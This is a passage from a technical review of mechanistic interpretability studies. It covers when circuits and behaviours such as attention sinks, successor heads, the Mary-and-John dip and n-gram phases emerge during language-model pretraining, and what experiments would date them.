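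Dahiya and Blondin's retrained model has 59 checkpoints between steps 100 and 3,000, compared with six official ones. This narrows the window containing the accuracy minimum from 4.2 billion tokens to about 0.2 billion. The true window is probably wider, because sampling error makes it hard to tell which of several neighbouring checkpoints has the lowest accuracy. With 300 prompts, the number they used for the official 160M model, an accuracy of about 30 percent has a standard error of 2.6 points.

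The dense run shows when each part of the mechanism appeared. Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to the 12 copying heads and to 15 suppressing heads that they had selected at step 10,000, the end of the run. The copying heads made the answer reliably worse from step 1,800, and the suppressing heads reliably improved it from step 6,000. Copying therefore appeared about 4,200 steps, or 8.8 billion tokens, before suppression.

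But step 1,800 is the earliest checkpoint at which they ran this test, so copying may have become harmful before then. Testing the saved checkpoints, which go back to the start of training, would show when the copying began. They also don't report the step at which the retrained model's accuracy rose back above 50 percent. If that was well before step 6,000, something other than these 15 heads must have started the recovery.

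The run with the best dates has the weakest causal evidence. Averaging the copying heads improved the logit difference by only 0.18 (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.36). One of the 200 matched groups did nearly as well as the chosen heads on this measure, and at least one did better on the stricter measure that includes a third name. The official 160M model has strong causal evidence, but its dates are poor.

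Stanford's GPT-2 runs may avoid this problem, because their checkpoints are much denser than Pythia's up to step 20,000. Dahiya and Blondin tested two of the ten runs and found the same order in both. At step 1,500, early processing of the repeated name was already harmful, while the later suppressing head had almost no effect. They give results only for that step and the end of training, so the denser checkpoints remain unused.

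### What is still missing

| Need | Subject-verb agreement | Mary-and-John dip |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | Under 2% to a median of 97%, in all ten 410M runs | Below chance, then recovery, in every Pythia run tested |
| Mechanism | Two heads in Pythia-1B at first, then one head and 18 neurons | Copying heads, then suppressing heads |
| Causal evidence | Interventions from step 1,000 to the end | Interventions at the low point and the end, and a transplant between them |
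| Date in official runs | Steps 512 to 2,000 | Lowest point between steps 1,000 and 3,000 in the 160M model |
| Training with the mechanism blocked | None | None |

The evidence on timing is better for agreement than for the dip, because Yao and colleagues intervened on the early heads at the checkpoints where the ability appeared. For the dip, the evidence about copying is equally good on timing, but the evidence for L8H9's role during recovery comes from its attention and output, which Dahiya and Blondin measured without intervening.

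Neither case has an experiment like the one Chen and colleagues ran on BERT, in which a penalty on syntactic attention during training reduced the grammatical improvement. For agreement, the penalty would have to cover all heads, since any of ten heads can lead. It could target attention from the position before the verb to the subject. The subject is usually several words back, so this would leave most attention to neighbouring words unpenalized and avoid the main weakness of the BERT experiment.

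Dahiya and Blondin came closest to testing the dip in a training experiment, by varying the data. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text and replaced a share of the sequences with Mary-and-John sentences. With no such sentences, the model never learned the task. With 5 or 15 percent, accuracy on new names dropped just below 50 percent and then rose to about 90 percent. With 30 percent, there was no dip. The mix of data can create or remove the dip, but the researchers planted the task in the data, and the experiments don't show which heads were responsible.

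The 1B models of Şahin and colleagues, trained without credit for completing repeated pairs, would only partly test whether copying causes the dip. In the example sentence, "to John" hasn't occurred before, so predicting "John" there doesn't complete a repeated pair, and the loss would still reward this kind of copying wherever it helps. A stricter test would leave out of the loss every token that has already appeared in the text. If the dip disappeared in a model trained this way, copying would be its cause.

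### Using the two cases to test detectors

The onset of agreement adds little as a target, because it overlaps with the formation of induction heads and several other changes in early Pythia. The later handover from L15H7 to L13H7 is more useful because it happens slowly, between about steps 5,000 and 50,000, while accuracy stays high. A detector that reports a sudden transition there is wrong, but one meant to measure internal reorganization should still register the change. The official checkpoints in this range are only 1,000 steps apart, so the head scores could be measured at much shorter intervals than they have been.

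Van der Wal and colleagues saw loss spikes in two of the ten 410M runs, and these two runs offer a sharper test. The number of neurons needed for agreement jumped at about step 83,000 in one run and step 123,000 in the other. The first run stayed accurate on agreement, but none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. The second lost much of its ability and relearned it with almost entirely new neurons. Both events come late in training, when there are few other changes to confuse them with. The loss spikes are easy to see, so the test is whether a detector can tell that one run only rebuilt its mechanism while the other also lost much of the ability for a time.

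The best new target is probably L8H9 in the official 160M model. Its attention to the repeated name rose from under 1 percent to 85 percent between steps 2,000 and 3,000, after induction heads had formed, and the transplant confirms that it can change the answer. Name movers may still be forming between those steps, so this may not be the only transition in that interval. Xu's participation ratio would be a natural signal to try on all 144 heads, not only L8H9.

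## Which candidate transitions still lack a verified mechanism?

Five other changes during pretraining could be natural transitions, but nobody has shown what produces any of them when it happens. The best candidate is the spread of attention sinks, which is abrupt in one model and occurs late enough to date precisely from public checkpoints. The others are the appearance of successor heads, the formation of a circuit for labelling sentences, a series of phases in which models' predictions resemble those based on simple word counts, and shifts in the grammatical preferences of a small OPT model.

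### How attention sinks spread

Xu classified a head as a sink if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times its average attention elsewhere and no other pattern, such as induction, scored higher. The table groups samples taken at similar points and gives the share of heads that met this test. The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens is derived from Xu's counts for each layer.

| Tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
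|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | | |
| 20 to 23 | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| 52 to 80 | 46% | 0% | |
| 104 to 117 | | 7% | 42% |
| 264 to 419 | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| 1,350 to 1,677 | | 81% | 72% |
| End of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

The share of heads that are sinks rose by 63 percentage points between two samples in OLMo. The largest rise between neighbouring samples was 19 points in Pythia and at most 32 in OLMoE. A jump as large as OLMo's could have occurred between samples in those two models only if some heads also stopped being sinks before the next sample, so the sharpness of the rise depends on the model.

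The jump may still be less sudden than it looks. If many heads shift their attention slowly and pass the ratio of 30 at about the same time, the share jumps even though each head changes gradually. In a separate count that used a threshold of 50 and ignored a head's other patterns, Xu found that OLMo already had 11 sinks at 10 billion tokens. Measuring average attention to the first token at existing checkpoints would show how abrupt the change is. Xu describes the samples at 117 and 264 billion tokens as adjacent published checkpoints, but they are steps 56,000 and 126,000. Ai2's model card lists a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which leaves 69 in between.

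Xu attributes the difference between Pythia and OLMo to their training text, and the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to the mixture-of-experts design. Each model had only one training run, and Ai2 lists different corpora for OLMo and OLMoE, so the comparisons don't isolate either cause.

Sinks followed a more regular pattern across layers, appearing first in the middle layers and spreading outward. OLMoE had sinks between layers 7 and 13 at 20 billion tokens, but none in layer 2 until about 2,500 billion. Layers 0 and 1 had no sinks in any model at any checkpoint.

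### What could set the date of the sinks

Most theories of attention sinks explain why a trained model has them, and few bear on when they form.

Softmax, the function that turns a head's matches into attention weights, forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to read. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) proposes that the first token becomes a sink, taking the surplus attention without contributing to the head's output. Models with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, formed no sinks at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. Those training runs in effect blocked the proposed mechanism, a test that subject-verb agreement and the Mary-and-John dip both lack. Sinks also appeared only after effective training on enough data, which explains why a new model has none. But softmax alone doesn't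 explain when sinks form, because Pythia and OLMo both use it, and OLMo had no sinks at 52 billion tokens, when at least 30 percent of Pythia's heads were sinks.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers their vectors could become too similar. A head that attends to the first token leaves the other tokens' vectors mostly unchanged. This fits the lack of sinks in the first two layers, where little blending has happened. However, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both have 16 layers, so depth can't explain why their sinks appear at different times. Sinks also depend on how developers pack text into training sequences. Models that always saw a special start token in first position lost their sinks when the researchers removed that token at test time. Models trained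 without it formed slightly weaker sinks on whatever token came first.

Another possible explanation is massive activations, a few extremely large values in the first token's vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the length of that vector jumps at the same layer where sinks begin. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports sinks in the layers after massive activations first appear. Both findings concern the order of layers in trained models. If sinks also followed massive activations during training, a new massive activation in an early layer could turn many later heads into sinks at once, which would explain a jump like OLMo's. Xu's counts only partly fit this explanation. At 117 billion tokens, all 19 of OLMo's sinks were in layers 3 to 5, but a massive activation before layer 3 would have reached the ten later layers too.

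Massive activations may not be necessary for attention sinks either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which weakening part of the training gradient suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. In its own account, massive activations arise at random, grow because of weight decay (which keeps parameters small), and then consolidate through competition. If they do start at random and the sinks depend on them, the training step at which sinks form should vary between seeds. PolyPythias has ten runs for each model size, so anyone can check this without training a model.

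The order of events within a sink head is a little clearer. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M and tracks how much a head's attention matrix could temporarily amplify a signal if applied repeatedly. In the typical head, this amplification matched a chance baseline through step 512 and had moved halfway to its final value by step 4,000. In 202 of 213 sink heads, the sink pattern was half formed at or before the checkpoint where the amplification had fallen halfway.

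It is still unclear how the spread of attention sinks affects a model's behaviour. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares two models with Pythia-410M's architecture, one ordinary and one with a gate on the output of attention. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers of the ordinary model and stayed much lower in the gated one. Linear probes on each layer predicted the next token about equally well in both, so a model may not need strong sinks if it trains without them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that removing the sinks completely from trained models made performance worse, while weakening them improved it. Chen and colleagues' warning that a trained model may have adapted to the part being removed applies here too.

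### Successor heads

Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence. To test for them, Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) took tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days and letters, and computed from the parameters what each head does with each token. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it favours the correct next item over all others of the same kind, and heads that score above one half count as successor heads. The team found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but not in GPT-2 Large.

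The mechanism in finished models is fairly clear. The first MLP layer turns a token into a vector that encodes its place in the sequence, partly through the last digit of its number, and the successor head maps that vector to the next item. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head favour "eighth". Another experiment, in Pythia-1.4B, replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its average on 64 prompts with numbered lists. On every prompt, replacing the successor head hurt the correct answer most.

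It is much less certain when successor heads form during training. Tigges and colleagues saw them emerge alongside induction heads, but Gould and colleagues saw no consistent abrupt change when they plotted the best successor score across the checkpoints of several Pythia models and one Stanford GPT-2 run.

The two studies measured different things. Tigges and colleagues added up the scores of the heads in a task's circuit at each checkpoint, and they caution that circuits found before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful. A head that already favoured the next item might therefore count only once the model could do the task, which could make a gradual rise look abrupt. The best single-head score avoids this problem but can hide one head taking over from another, as L11H0 did from L5H9 late in Pythia-160M's training.

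Stanford's checkpoints are dense enough to determine how the score rises, and computing it requires no text. Nobody has ablated a successor head at the step where it forms, or trained a model with a loss that excludes predictions of the next item in an ordered sequence. Since the heads form in models with 31 million parameters, that training run would take little compute.

### A circuit for labelling sentences

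Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models label a sentence from examples in the prompt. Each example pairs a sentence with an arbitrary label, so that complaints might be followed by one invented word and compliments by another. In three finished models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the team found a circuit that works roughly as follows:

1. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the vector of its label.
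2. Reader heads at the end of the prompt attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and later heads and MLP layers help turn them into an answer.
3. If no label has occurred twice, the readers attend to the first token instead and the model favours no label. Gao and Gao call this the null action.

In Qwen3-4B, ablating 20 reader heads reduced the correct label's log-probability lead over the other label by 0.74, while ablating random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. The evidence about training comes from a different model family, OLMo 2, which was tested with 30 prompts of each kind at 11 checkpoints.

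| Ability | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens, the first checkpoint tested | By 42 billion, the first checkpoint tested |
| Null action | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Matching labels by class | Never | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the abilities always develop in this order, because a model must be able to copy before it can suppress copying. But neither model shows the whole sequence, since the 1B model never learned to match by class and the 7B model already had the other two abilities at its first checkpoint.

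The null action in the 1B model is the clearest change. On 30 prompts where no label repeated, the share that still received a label fell from 60 to 13 percent between neighbouring samples, a drop far too large to be chance. Class matching in the 7B model is less certain. It was 67 percent correct at 630 billion tokens, and random guessing between two labels would do at least that well about one time in 20.

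The causal evidence in OLMo 2 is also limited. Ablating 16 duplicate-token heads removed the preference for a repeated label at the first 1B checkpoint, which supports the copying step. But in the trained 1B model, ablating them increased how often prompts without repeats received a label, from 17 to 73 percent, the opposite of the effect in Qwen. OLMo 2 may therefore use a different circuit. Gao and Gao report no ablation of its reader heads.

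Attention sinks might also help produce the null action. When Gao and Gao zeroed the first position's value in every layer of Qwen, the readers' attention moved away from that position, and the correct label's lead fell by 0.76 on prompts without repeated labels. If the null action depends on sinks, sinks must form first. The available dates are consistent with this order, since sinks spread in OLMo 1B by 264 billion tokens and the null action appeared in OLMo 2 1B after 315 billion. But these are different models, and measuring both in OLMo 2 1B would test the order directly.

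Gao and Gao also trained models with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. In six runs where the examples always predicted the answer, the models never developed the signal that suppresses the readers until a label repeats. Gao and Gao then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. The models learned this version in four of five runs, and developed the signal in all four. The training data can determine whether this part of the circuit forms, at least in a very small model.

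### Phases of n-gram prediction

An n-gram model predicts a word from how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in a corpus. A 1-gram model uses only the word's overall frequency. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters and saved 222 checkpoints of each. At step 100, 99.8 percent of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a period. Their predictions were most like a 1-gram model's at about step 1,000, or 33 million tokens, and then most like those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn.

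Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same order in all the models they studied in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Mamba and RWKV models, which process text without attention heads. For three architectures trained with six seeds each, the predictions of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 on.

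The n-gram phases replicate better than any other candidate, but they are probably not a transition in the strict sense. The resemblance to each n-gram model rises and falls, with no single step where one phase ends. The phases also appear in Mamba and RWKV, so attention heads are not a necessary part of the explanation. The same sequence could arise in any model that learns common patterns before rare ones.

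Chang and colleagues found that the loss on a particular word in context often rises or falls suddenly, and at similar points in different runs. A word's loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same word's curve in another run than to those of 99.93 percent of other words. To find a mechanism, researchers could start with the bigram (2-gram) phase, since Michaelov and colleagues cite work that identified bigram circuits in Pythia. Ablating those circuits at the checkpoints where the model's predictions are closest to bigram predictions would show whether the circuits cause the phase.

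### Change points in grammatical preference

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested it during training on the 67 sets of BLiMP sentence pairs. For each set, they measured the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used two change-point methods, CUSUM and the ruptures library, to find the training step at which the gap shifted.

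| Preference for the grammatical sentences | Sets | Average step, CUSUM | Average step, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The methods often disagree about individual sets. For causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and ruptures gives step 8,200. For another set, they give steps 350 and 9,750.

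The version of CUSUM in this study probably accounts for some of the disagreement. It picks the point where the average gap after it differs most from the average before it, without adjusting for how many checkpoints are on each side. One noisy value near the end of training can therefore determine the date. For example, if the gap at six checkpoints is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the lasting change comes after the second checkpoint, where the averages differ by 1.5. But the formula picks the point before the last checkpoint, where they differ by 2.4. The ruptures dates are coarse, with only five distinct values in the published list, about 1,400 to 2,000 steps apart.

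24 sets stay wrong from early in training. Manna and colleagues suggest that some of these errors arise because the ungrammatical sentences contain more common bigrams. For example, "What is" is more common than "What" followed by most nouns. That would link the errors to the n-gram phases, but the team didn't connect the timing to any model component. Running the syntactic-head and induction tests on the saved checkpoints would be a first step. Training on 100 million words also takes little enough compute to repeat with several seeds and evenly spaced checkpoints.

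### Which candidates are late enough to date well

The induction transition in Pythia falls between two consecutive official checkpoints, and the number of tokens seen roughly doubles between them. The sinks in OLMo 1B jump over an interval with 69 skipped checkpoints, each only about 1 or 2 percent further into training than the one before. The sinks in Pythia 1B spread more slowly, from step 3,000 to the end of training, a period with 141 official checkpoints. The handover between successor heads in Pythia-160M happens late enough in training to be dated to within 1,000 steps. The null action in OLMo 2 1B falls between steps 150,000 and 400,000, and the gap between sampled checkpoints limits how precisely it can be dated.

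The n-gram phases and the learning of word forms both come much earlier and overlap with other changes. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia's preference for correct forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love", starts to rise by about 100 million tokens (step 50) and levels off between 1 and 10 billion. They didn't look for the components responsible.

| Candidate | What changes | Mechanism | Causal test | Date | Replication across seeds | Cheapest useful experiment |
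|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | Share of sink heads; no linked behaviour | Competing theories | Sigmoid and gated training runs in other models | OLMo 1B: 117 to 264 billion tokens | One run per 1B-scale model | Measure first-token attention and vector length at OLMo's skipped checkpoints |
| Successor heads | Next item in a sequence becomes more likely | Clear in finished Pythia-1.4B | Ablation in the finished model | Disputed; near induction heads or gradual | Not compared | Score Stanford's dense checkpoints, then ablate the head where the score rises |
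| Labelling circuit | Copying, null action, class matching | Clear in Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama | In OLMo 2, duplicate-token heads only | Null action in OLMo 2 1B: 315 to 839 billion tokens | One run per size | Test more checkpoints in that gap and ablate the heads there |
| n-gram phases | Predictions resemble 1- to 5-gram models in turn | Unknown; doesn't require attention heads | None | 1-gram peak in GPT-2: 33 million tokens | Strong, across seeds and architectures | Ablate Pythia's bigram circuits at the bigram peak |
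| BLiMP shifts in OPT | Preference for grammatical sentences | Unknown | None | Methods differ by up to a factor of 28 | One run | Retrain with several seeds and dense checkpoints; penalize syntactic attention in one run |
| Word forms | Preference for correct forms | Unknown | None | Pythia: from about 0.1 billion tokens | Not compared | Repeat the test on PolyPythias, then look for the heads involved |
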